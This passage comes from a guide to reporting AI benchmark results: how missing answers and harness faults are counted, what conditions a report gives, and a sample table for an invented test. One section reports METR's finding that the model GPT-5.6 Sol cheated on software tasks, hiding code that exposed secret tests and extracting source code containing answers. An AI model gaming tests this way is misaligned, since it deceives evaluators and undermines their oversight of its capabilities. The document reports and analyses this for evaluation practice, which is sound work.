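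Readers can judge a score with missing answers only if the report states how many are missing and how it counted them. Starace's 28-point difference between harnesses for Opus leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong, the difference is 14 points. OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because it could not get the other 23 to run.

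### When the successes are in doubt

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

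The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits Sol with solving problems it had avoided. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

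METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on elicitation. Its report is a good example of disclosure because it includes all three figures and the fact that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

### What to report

Scores can't be compared unless their test conditions are reported. ARC Prize says it runs its verification programme for this reason, because the results that companies report themselves often use different tasks and prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they audited gave even the date of the evaluation, which readers need to tell whether better models were already available. In the median paper, the models tested were 10.45 points behind the best public model on an index of AI capability.

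Several groups now offer detailed checklists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft from January 2026 that covers choosing, running and reporting a benchmark test, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, provide a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance as well as reporting it. Much of what a reader needs fits into a short table. This one is for an invented test with the same numbers as the paired comparison:

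| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Running Python raises Model A's score on letter strings with unfamiliar alphabets |
| Model and date | Model A, version of 2 November 2026, through its developer's own interface, tested 10–12 November |
| Tasks | 120 new puzzles, each with a freshly shuffled alphabet, unpublished before the test |
| Tuning | 40 other puzzles, with five prompts and four hours of work for each condition |
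| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, 20,000 tokens per puzzle, no internet access |
| Difference between conditions | Python, and one sentence in the prompt that mentions it |
| Attempts and marking | One answer per puzzle, with the right letters accepted in any format |
| Score | 55.0% without Python (66 of 120) and 62.5% with it (75 of 120) |
| Paired result | 15 puzzles gained and 6 lost, exact McNemar *p* = 0.08, test chosen in advance |
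| Repeat runs | 64 and 68 right without Python, 73 and 77 with it |
| Range over five prompts | 51.7–57.5% without Python, 59.2–65.0% with it |
| Failures | Without Python, 50 wrong answers and 4 cut off at the token limit; with it, 42 and 3; all counted as wrong |
| Refusals and cheating | None found in the transcripts, all of which are published |
| Cost | $4.80 per run without Python, $13.20 with it |
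| Conclusion | Python probably helps Model A on these puzzles, but a larger set is needed to confirm it; the test does not compare Model A with people or other models |
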